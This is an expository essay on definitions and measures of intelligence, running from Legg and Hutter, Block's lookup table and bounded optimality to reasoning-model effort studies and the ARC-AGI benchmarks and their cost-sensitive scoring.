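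Dominitz and Manski also point out that weighting environments by probability is only one way to judge decisions under uncertainty. Two other rules need no weights, and both would put B ahead of A in the example. The maximin rule selects the choice with the best worst-case result, and B's worst reward is 0.5 while A's is 0. The minimax-regret rule selects the choice whose largest shortfall from the best available result is smallest. B falls short of A by 0.4 in environment 1, while A falls short of B by 1 in environment 2.

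Neither rule could rank agents over all computable environments, though. One environment gives no reward no matter what the agent does, so every agent's worst result is zero. And for every agent there are environments that give full reward only for a long series of actions that the agent is very unlikely to take, so the largest shortfall always approaches 1. A measure that covers every computable environment therefore needs to weight them somehow. Dominitz and Manski would rather narrow the set of environments. In their view, intelligence lies in working out which states of the world are realistic possibilities, without assuming too much or ignoring credible information. They admit that "realistic" is as hard to define as "intelligent".

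### Chess programs, language models and AI agents

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a fairly long description. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation ranks above it. A learner that also remembers the previous step ranks higher still, since it can discover, for instance, that alternating between two actions brings more reward. Planning two steps ahead raises the score again.

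A language model can take part in any of these environments once someone encodes the observations and rewards as text. It would probably score far above Deep Blue, but nobody can calculate its exact score because K is not computable. Much of its knowledge might add little to that score, because a simple reference machine gives most of the weight to environments with very short programs, and medicine or contract law would need very long ones. AIXI would score higher but starts with no knowledge of the Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because agents that start with such knowledge do better here.

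Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI, as a learning algorithm, should be compared with a model's design and training method rather than with the trained model. Alternatively, they say, AIXI could be given the same training data before it is compared with the trained model. They also consider current models weak at continual learning and robust planning. Both weaknesses would lower a model's score, since an agent scores higher by adapting throughout its time in an environment.

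AI agents fit the formula more naturally, because they act and observe the results. Here π stands for the whole system, including the model, its notes and the software that runs it. Keeping notes can raise the score for the same reason that a longer memory helped the simple learner. Additional inference compute raises the score only if it brings more reward. The formula leaves out the extra cost that Jaffe and Sherburn recorded when Opus 5.0 kept thinking during its experiments. It also leaves out Chen's requirement that an agent benefit from its own predictions, since the reward can stand for a goal the user has set. Creativity counts only as far as it improves results, and an agent can score well with foolish goals as easily as with wise ones.

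The formula gives each of these systems a degree of intelligence but sets no threshold for being intelligent. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, because some environments reward any action. The human score can't serve as a threshold either, because nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter suspect that it may not be very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

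Genewein and colleagues see no need for an exact threshold on this scale. They informally define human-level artificial general intelligence as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Both thresholds are based on comparisons with people, not derived from the formula. Hernández-Orallo's test has no pass mark either. Its scale starts at zero bits and has no upper end, and he estimates that it can already grade problems up to about 190 bits beyond the strongest model he tested. Some philosophers doubt that a single scale suits AI at all.

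## Limits on time, memory and knowledge as part of the definition

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, two agents that always act alike are equally intelligent, whatever goes on inside them. The best-known argument against this view comes from Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which describes a machine that looks up its replies. Block was arguing against a definition drawn from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. That definition equates intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

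### Block's table

A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies make sense. For consistency, they might write the replies that one person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha, would give. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

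The machine would pass, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He requires only that a machine not work like the table; it need not think as people do. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, is the reason it lacks intelligence. This reply would save a purely behavioural definition only if the table behaves differently from Aunt Bertha, and Block designed the table so that an hour of typing would not reveal a difference.

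The obvious objection is size. Suppose a conversation has only 100 words, from a vocabulary of 20,000. The number of possible sequences is

20,000^100 = 2^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^430

Most possible word sequences are gibberish, and the programmers could leave them out, but too many would remain. English carries about five bits of information per word, which leaves about 2^500, or 10^150, plausible 100-word sequences, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block's own figure for an hour's test was 10^1500, from 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each.

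Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim, just as a definition of life fails if it counts paper clips as alive. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible, because if matter in some region can be divided without end, the tapes could fit inside a human head.

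### What the size of the universe rules out

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that the lookup table is possible in principle. He asks how much a definition must add to exclude it, and whether a conversation can test for the addition. His condition is that the agent must reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had considered a similar amendment, but called it ad hoc and pointed out that anyone who adopts it has conceded that inner workings matter. Shieber answers that the condition is not ad hoc, because it states exactly that the agent must not have memorised its replies.

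Shieber borrows an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, to test for this from outside. Suppose someone claims that two huge networks have different structures. A sceptic secretly picks one, scrambles its labels and asks which it was. Anyone who can tell the structures apart will answer correctly every time. If the structures are the same, the person can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The sceptic can make the chance of error as small as desired by repeating the test, though this is never a proof in the usual sense.

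Random questions can reveal a general capacity. Say that a machine has the capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge tries k conversations at random, and the machine replies sensibly in 75% of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do this is at most e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that has memorised only a few conversations needs little storage, but it will fail because the judge is unlikely to pick those conversations. To pass, it would have to store a large share of all possible conversations.

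Shieber then calculates how long conversations can be before such a table no longer fits in the universe. He generously assumes that every region of space at the smallest scale recognised in physics can hold one bit, which gives at most 10^200 bits. A table for conversations of n bits needs about 2^n entries, so it becomes too large once n reaches roughly 670, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Later work in physics puts the limit nearer 10^120 bits, and by the same reasoning a table for conversations of 80 words would be too large. This later limit depends on a region's surface area and holds however finely matter can be divided, so it also rules out fitting Block's tapes in a human head.

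The same reasoning applies to a language model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which reduces Shieber's 140 words to about nine. If such a model copes with much longer conversations on topics its developers could not foresee, it isn't using a table of replies.

This does not show what the model does instead. Block suggested that a small table might be enough with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out words such as "father" and returned a stock question. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that the Turing test is sufficient. His method also depends on a judge who chooses questions freely. If the judge keeps to topics the machine's makers have prepared it for, the transcript can impress an outsider without proving anything. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness when their questions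 appear in a model's training data.

Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, used the table to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that no computer could match the insight of human mathematicians. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argues that people judge each other conscious after a short exchange, which he puts at no more than 10^20 bits. A table of all such exchanges is finite, so some program would pass the test. Anyone who thinks that machines can't pass must therefore argue that every program that could pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this.

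Aaronson also reports the view that efficiency distinguishes a mind from a fake. On this view, a compact program would need representations of abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason, which is much of what people expect of a mind. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but does not endorse it, so unlike Shieber, he does not defend behavioural tests.

However, the table is wasteful only in its use of memory. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, a 2021 paper, points out that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum. The table would therefore rank above Aunt Bertha under a definition based only on time.

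Block's strongest objection to any such condition is that it may be either too strict or too loose. If it bans methods whose use of time or memory grows exponentially, it may exclude people, whose own thinking may use such methods and succeed only because everyday problems are short. If it allows methods that delay this growth for long enough, a cleverly compressed table might qualify. Shieber's figures make that very unlikely for a table of replies to everything. However, Block also describes a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body and so behaves as that person would. Its use of time and memory need not grow exponentially, and he thinks it isn't intelligent either. Fewer readers will share that intuition. Block later told Shieber that a related claim, about a robot that works by simulating a person's psychology, went too far.

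For machines that someone could build, these figures support Legg and Hutter's view that a definition doesn't need to mention resource limits, since physics already rules out the table. Some machines that do fit in the universe use their resources far better than others, and the figures don't settle whether a definition should take that into account.

### Satisficing and bounded optimality

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon began to develop bounded rationality in the 1950s as an alternative to the economists' ideal chooser, who compares every option and takes the best. Real people lack the time and information to do that. Simon proposed that they satisfice, meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. For example, a person selling a house can't wait for every possible offer, so they set an acceptable price, take the first bid that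 reaches it, and lower the price if none does.

Satisficing describes a way of choosing, but it leaves open how high the standard should be. A seller who accepts the first bid of any size also satisfices. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian supplied an exact standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Bounded optimality means running the best program possible on a given machine in a given environment:

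l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), over all programs l in L_M

- M is the machine, with its particular speed and memory.
- L_M is the set of programs that can run on M.
- Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs program l, including any delays.
- E is the environment or class of environments, and U measures how well things go there.
- V is the expected value of U, and argmax picks the program for which V is highest.

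V resembles the expected reward in Legg and Hutter's formula, but here the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. Russell and Subramanian consider a mail-sorting machine that can read addresses more accurately by taking longer, but even a perfect reading is useless if it comes after the letter has gone past.

Bounded optimality also avoids a regress in which an agent spends time working out how long to think, then more time working out how long to spend on that calculation, and so on. Russell and Subramanian judge the finished program as a whole, so it does not matter whether the program plans its own thinking, follows a fixed rule or has a good designer. It can even be a lookup table, which may well be the best program for playing noughts and crosses on a machine with plenty of memory and a slow processor.

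Defining intelligence as bounded optimality would awkwardly count a thermostat as intelligent if its program is the best its circuits can run, but exclude a chess player who occasionally blunders. Bounded optimality measures how well a program uses its machine, not how much the machine can do. A definition could use it to judge designs, but would still need some measure of achievement to compare the systems themselves.

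### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Psychologists needed something easier to apply to people, whose "programs" nobody can list. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose to explain human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. In simplified form, the best strategy is

h* = argmax [expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of computing h], over all strategies h in H

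Here H is the set of strategies that a brain can carry out. The researcher starts with the problem a person has to solve, proposes which strategies are available and what resources each one uses, and works out which one does best. The researcher then compares the behavior this strategy would produce with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two disagree.

Suppose an agent can use a rule of thumb that gives a result worth 0.80 after one second, or a search that gives one worth 0.95 after 30 seconds. The better choice depends on how much value is lost with each second of delay.

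| Cost per second | Rule of thumb | Search | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 | Rule of thumb |
| 0.001 | 0.80 − 0.001 = 0.799 | 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92 | Search |

Searching and using the rule are equally good when each second spent reduces the value of the result by about 0.005, which is the extra value of 0.15 divided by the extra 29 seconds. An agent that always searches would do badly in an emergency, and one that always uses the rule would miss better results when it has plenty of time. By this standard, an agent that can quickly tell which situation it is in is more intelligent than either.

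Dividing value by time would give a different answer. The rule of thumb scores 0.80 per second and the search about 0.03, so the rule ranks higher however much a second is worth. A ratio favours small, quick gains even when the agent has no better use for its time. Subtracting the value of the time used avoids this fault, but it requires an exchange rate between seconds and value, so it depends on prices, as Hanson's production function does.

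The main weakness of resource-rational analysis is that researchers can choose how much weight to give time, effort and errors. With the right weights, almost any mistake can look like a sensible use of limited resources. The analysis becomes testable when a researcher changes the weights and predicts the effect. For example, people who estimate a quantity often start from a number they have just seen, the anchor, and adjust it too little. If each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the last, stopping early can be reasonable. In an experiment that Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues published in 2018, people's estimates stayed closer to the anchor when taking time was penalized and moved further from it when errors were penalized. Resource-rational analysis predicts both effects, which a fixed inability to adjust would not explain.

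### How long reasoning models think

The same choice between a quick answer and a long search arises for reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The length of this text is a rough measure of the inference compute they use, so researchers can check whether the models use more compute on harder problems.

On the whole, reasoning models put more effort into harder problems. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues compared the length of a model's reasoning with the time people took on seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and visual puzzles. The model wrote more on the problems that took people longer, and also on the kinds of task that took people longer overall. We would expect this if the model fits its effort to difficulty, but the correlation can't show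 that the amount of effort was right, because an agent that always thought ten times too long would produce the same correlation.

Reasoning models often did more work than easy problems required. Xingyu Chen and colleagues, in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), found that QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model, produced 13 successive solutions when they asked for the sum of two and three. On the mathematics problems that such models got right, the first solution was usually correct, so most of the rest was checking. The worked example suggests one explanation. If training rewards correct answers and does not penalize length, thirteen solutions score as well as one. In that case the waste comes from the developers' choice not to penalize length, and the model may be using its resources quite well by the standard on which they trained it.

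Very hard problems produced the opposite pattern. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made larger step by step, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, up to about the size at which the models began to fail. Beyond that size it got shorter, although the models had not reached their limit on length.

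Shojaee and colleagues attributed the decline to a basic limit in the models' reasoning. It may also have been sensible in some cases. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks, and the models had to list every move. The researcher Alex Lawsen objected that the longest lists would not fit into the models' output, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution. By Lieder and Griffiths's standard, an agent should put little effort into a problem it has no chance of solving, but it should not give up on one that more thought would solve. The length of the reasoning alone can't show whether a model was right to stop early. A fairer test would vary the reward for success and the penalty for longer reasoning, and check whether the model's effort changed accordingly.

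These experiments used models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, which were several generations old by December 2026. They show that language models could already fit effort to difficulty, and that they erred mostly at the extremes. Newer models may have different faults, though Fable 5.1's habits in *TasteVal* suggest that stopping at the right time was still a weakness in 2026.

### Wang's insufficient knowledge and resources

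All these approaches take an agent's resources as given and evaluate how well it uses them. Pei Wang goes further by defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", where "insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator's memory is limited but sufficient, because the calculator rejects any sum that would need more. In Wang's view, most AI systems likewise avoid insufficiency by not attempting anything beyond their scope.

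A system whose resources are insufficient has to be finite, work in real time and be open. Every real machine is finite, but Wang expects an intelligent one to manage its own shortages. *Intelligence under restriction* gives the example of an ordinary computer with a full disk, where the user has to decide what to delete. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any time and that answers lose value as time passes. An ordinary program that takes three seconds usually has no result after two, and its result doesn't improve if the user waits another four. An open system accepts any task or information it can read, even if the task is beyond its skills or the information contradicts its beliefs.

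Wang defines adaptation as a system's attempt, within its own lifetime, to use past experience to deal with the future. An adjustment still counts as adaptive if it makes matters worse because the world changed in a way that experience gave no reason to expect. The opposite of intelligence is therefore an ability that never changes, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in machines. Instinct is simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable world, and neither helps in a completely unpredictable one.

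Wang compares his definition with Simon's bounded rationality and Russell's bounded optimality. Bounded rationality lets a system restrict itself to tasks it can manage, and Simon used the idea mainly to explain human behaviour, not to define AI. Bounded optimality selects one program from a given set. Wang's system, NARS, has to assemble its solutions from smaller steps while it runs, under time pressure it can't predict. It works on many tasks at once and divides its time among them according to priorities it learns. If the same question comes up twice, NARS may go through different steps the second time because its memory has changed.

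Wang also responds to Legg and Hutter's claim that resource limits have no place in a definition. He notes that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or implicit. He also notes that people do not usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility, which is essentially what AIXI does. He adds that giving a limited system more resources need not make it come to resemble one with unlimited resources. If he is right, engineers may learn little about real systems by studying the ideal case.

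Under Wang's definition, a machine no longer needs intelligence for a task once engineers have found an efficient procedure for it, because the machine then has sufficient knowledge. AI researchers often complain that people stop calling a problem AI as soon as a machine solves it, but Wang thinks people are right to do so.

### Experts, geniuses and dirty dishes

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with shortages is a key marker of intelligence but think Wang overemphasises it. They describe two kinds of system that seem intelligent but fit his definition badly. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of their own movements, so they can find their way when one of these fails. A "Fragile Genius" does something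 extraordinary but can't cope when conditions change, like a composer of brilliant symphonies who can't reliably get fed or dressed. They add that most people today are fragile geniuses, as few could find food or build shelter without others' help. They want the definition to give more weight to the difficulty of an agent's tasks and its success at them.

Wang can partly answer the bee example. He allows that an intelligent system can have enough knowledge for some tasks, provided that it lacks enough for its situation as a whole. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply and ask the reader to imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every field. By Wang's definition, such an expert would have needed intelligence to become one but would have no further use for it. Few people would describe a master of every subject that way, so Crosby and Shevlin's proposal is closer to ordinary use. It is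 less exact, however, because they do not specify how much task success should count.

Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, considers Wang's definition the most important so far but finds "adaptation" too broad, because it also covers species evolving and sand taking the shape of a bucket. He would define intelligence as "discretionarily constrained" adaptation, meaning that the agent or someone else can impose any condition, such as washing the dishes without breaking them or finishing before noon. No one can impose such conditions on evolution. Wang had already excluded evolution by requiring adaptation within one lifetime, so the new phrase mainly adds goals to the definition.

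Thórisson also sees creativity in Wang's definition, although it doesn't use the word. The physical world always presents something new, and nobody could prepare a table of responses even for an hour's walk through a city. An agent that lacks the knowledge it needs has to produce new sequences of actions, so Thórisson regards a highly intelligent agent without creativity as a contradiction in terms. If this is right, the everyday definition need not add "creatively" to the use of resources, because acting with limited resources already requires creativity. The argument covers only solutions that are new to the agent. A child who works out how to open a gate is creative in this sense, even if millions of children have done it before.

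### Whether a language model adapts

Wang does not consider language models intelligent. In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he argues that such a model imitates the way people use language, while an intelligent system uses language to meet its own needs. He observed that ChatGPT reasoned well in some cases and badly in others, often depending on how much training data it had for each. Because logic is the same for every subject, he concluded that the model was copying human reasoning rather than performing it. In his words, "ChatGPT thinks" really means "people think". Block made a similar objection to his table, whose puns came from its programmers.

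In *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning* (2025), the slides for a talk, Wang acknowledges that new versions of the models usually fix some earlier failures and that the models can solve many reasoning problems, but he maintains that they do so without a reasoning mechanism in the traditional sense. They can learn a rule of inference only as acquired knowledge, whereas a logical system has its rules built in. Test scores can't settle this objection, because it concerns how the models get their answers rather than how good the answers are.

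A model's weights normally stay fixed in use, which raises an obvious question under Wang's definition, although neither argument relies on it. By itself, a model with fixed weights has the constant ability that Wang calls computation, because given the same text, it will produce the same probabilities for what comes next a year from now as it does today.

A model can respond to experience within a conversation, because its behaviour changes as the text does. If a user explains the rules of an invented game, the model can play it a few messages later, and a correction can alter how it plays. The model is applying a fixed function to a longer input, but the same description fits NARS, whose grammar, inference rules and control routines are mostly built in, while experience changes the beliefs, goals and skills in its memory. If NARS can adapt with a fixed core and a changing memory, so can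 the model. The clearest difference is how long the effect lasts, since a model without stored notes starts the next conversation with no record of the game.

Notes remove much of this difference. An AI agent that records what worked, and reads the record before its next task, carries experience from one task to another. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a chatbot reaches that limit, the surrounding software often decides what to drop, much as the user decides what to delete from a full disk. An agent may instead make that decision itself by choosing what to keep in its notes. Notes are still a less efficient form of memory than practice, because a person who has practised a skill no longer needs the instructions, while an agent with fixed weights has to use inference compute to reread its notes each time.

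Language models do best on openness. They accept requests on any subject, including ones they can't fulfil and ones that contradict what they learned in training. They also accept constraints such as Thórisson's deadline for the dishes. They do less well on real time, because a plain chatbot receives nothing new while it works on a reply. An agent that has to divide a fixed number of hours among several experiments, as in *TasteVal*, is closer to the situation Wang describes.

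Whether AI meets Wang's definition depends largely on what one counts as the system. The weights alone do not adapt, a model adapts briefly during a conversation, and an agent that keeps lasting notes meets most of Wang's conditions. Wang also says that one system can be more intelligent than another by adapting more efficiently, but he gives no scale for this and doubts that a fixed set of problems could measure it.

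## Intelligence as learning efficiently: the ARC tests

Wang gives no scale for how efficiently a system adapts, but Chollet (2019) proposed one in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet, who then worked at Google, starts by objecting to judging AI by its skill at a task, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data.

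OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

As an extreme case, Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the move stored with it. With enough data it could play any video game well, yet it would be no better than before at handling anything unlike its data. The program resembles Block's table of replies, except that the match need not be exact. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 generalised in much the same limited way.

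Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also help with other tasks. Deep Blue's strength at chess came from its programmers and its search. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

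### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is the level the system has to reach on a task, and value is how much the evaluator cares about that task. The task's solution is the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Each of the other three terms is a fraction of that program's length, measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

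- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the training examples nor the system's starting state supplies. It is zero if the simplest program that fits the examples also handles every new case.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while it learns. If a slow learner needs the same information twice, it counts twice.

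The full version also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets a lower score.

Suppose three learners reach the same skill at the same task, with these invented figures:

| Learner | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
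| Slow | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| Well prepared | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The learner whose makers supplied most of the solution needs the least experience, but it scores lowest because it has little left to work out. A system scores close to zero on a task it could already do at the start.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so a test can at best approximate this comparison. It can do so by giving everyone the same few examples and relying only on knowledge that everyone has. If two systems start with about the same knowledge and see the same data, the one that solves more new tasks learns more efficiently.

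Chollet argues that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and that the only range researchers can sensibly use today is the one that matters to people. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he does not want a single scale for all possible agents. Human thinking is specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

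### ARC-AGI-1 and the price of o3's score

The paper introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, followed by a new input. In one task, each input contains a red shape and a blue shape, and in the output the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The test-taker has to infer the rule and construct the missing output from scratch, including its size. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

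The tasks use no words or cultural symbols. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge: knowing that objects hold together and persist, knowing that some things pursue goals, and understanding basic number and geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%. In a public contest in 2020, the best program solved about 20% of the tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

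Language models made little progress on the test until they began to reason before answering. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of the tasks at about $20 each, and 87.5% with 172 times as much inference compute. At the same price for compute, the second run would have cost about $3,400 a task, compared with about $5 for a person. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, later raised its estimates of o3's costs about tenfold.

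The two runs used the same model with the same training. In the 2019 formula, only the skill term differs between them, so the expensive run ranks higher. Dividing the score by the cost instead makes the cheap run about 150 times better.

### ARC-AGI-2 and three ways to rank the same systems

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to infer, often by combining several. People took about five minutes per task, up from about 30 seconds. Every task was solved by at least two untrained people. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for plain language models and single-digit percentages for reasoning models. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* used o3's result as evidence that AI was not close to human-level general intelligence. By November 2026 the top score was 95.8%.

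The results from late 2025, which ARC Prize published with costs, show how far a ranking can depend on which resource one counts:

| System | Score | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner (NVIDIA's team) | 24% | $0.20 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software for refining its answers | 54% | $30 | 1.8 |

The Gemini system ranks first by score and last by points per dollar. The contest entry looks best by cost, but NVIDIA's team had trained its small model on artificial tasks made for the purpose. In Chollet's terms, part of the model's skill came from that data, so counting experience would lower the contest entry's standing most. The comparison is rough, since contest entries and commercial models are tested on different private sets of tasks. Cost gaps this large are common, though. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026),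 a survey of systems that attempted the tests, found that some systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

Contest entries have since caught up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in results released on 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with a system that runs offline, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

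### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels that build on one another. Nothing moves until the player acts, so thinking time is unlimited in principle.

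The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes intelligence as efficiency and lists several resources that a test could count, including time, computation, risk and the number of situations explored. It chose to count only actions. A program that tries everything uses many of them, while one that soon understands the game uses few. For each level,

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

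where the ratio in brackets can't exceed 1.15. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that finishes in 25 scores (20 ÷ 25)² = 64%. One that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. The Foundation stops an agent at about that point, because long runs are expensive and would add almost nothing to the score.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. If an agent scores 64% on each of the first three levels and then gets stuck, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 64%, or about 26%. The final score is the average over all games.

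The human baseline comes from tests in San Francisco. Ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize (2026) said at launch that humans score 100%, meaning that people can solve every game, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

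### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best language model scored about 0.5%. The table gives some later results. In the standard set-up, a model sees the game and carries forward any notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
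|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its other publications. The two November scores on the standard set-up come from newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize does not label the set-up for Fable's 97.7%, but it must differ from the one that produced 79%.

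Which of the two leading models scores higher depends on the set-up. Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points on the standard set-up, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two on the adapted one.

OpenAI had pointed out the effect in July. At the time, the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not to the plans behind them. It also lost the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With the reasoning kept and the record summarised, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

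Chollet accepted this kind of change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He thought it fair to use general settings available to any customer, but ruled out software designed for the test. The Foundation had already tested such software. Researchers developed helper programs on three public games, and the Foundation then tried them on others. With one program, from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the strategy its developers had supplied suited only the first.

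Memory affected the scores more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up with its reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% on the standard set-up at maximum effort. The weights were the same each time, so an efficiency score measures the model and its memory together. A person who forgot the plan after every move would also need far more moves.

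In the December contest results, the best offline entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. Tufa Labs built the entry for the contest, so the score reflects the lab's preparation as well as the system's learning.

### What an action count leaves out

The Foundation doesn't count reasoning steps or tool use as actions, so brute-force search between moves doesn't lower an agent's score. An agent that has worked out a game's rules can try thousands of moves in its reasoning, or in a program it writes, and then play only the best one. In a separate trial that let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model wrote search programs and planners for individual games.

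This is consistent with Chollet's formula, which measures how efficiently a system uses information. He suggested that other definitions could add penalties for computation, time, energy or risk, and expected these to matter in specialised applications. Counting actions alone makes most sense when acting uses far more resources than thinking, for example when each action is a chemical experiment.

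Counting moves may also put people at a disadvantage. The testers received a fixed fee and $5 for every game they finished, but nothing extra for finishing in few moves. Working out what a key will do can take much longer than pressing it. By Lieder and Griffiths's standard, a person who presses it to find out is making good use of limited time, but the extra moves lower their score on ARC-AGI-3.

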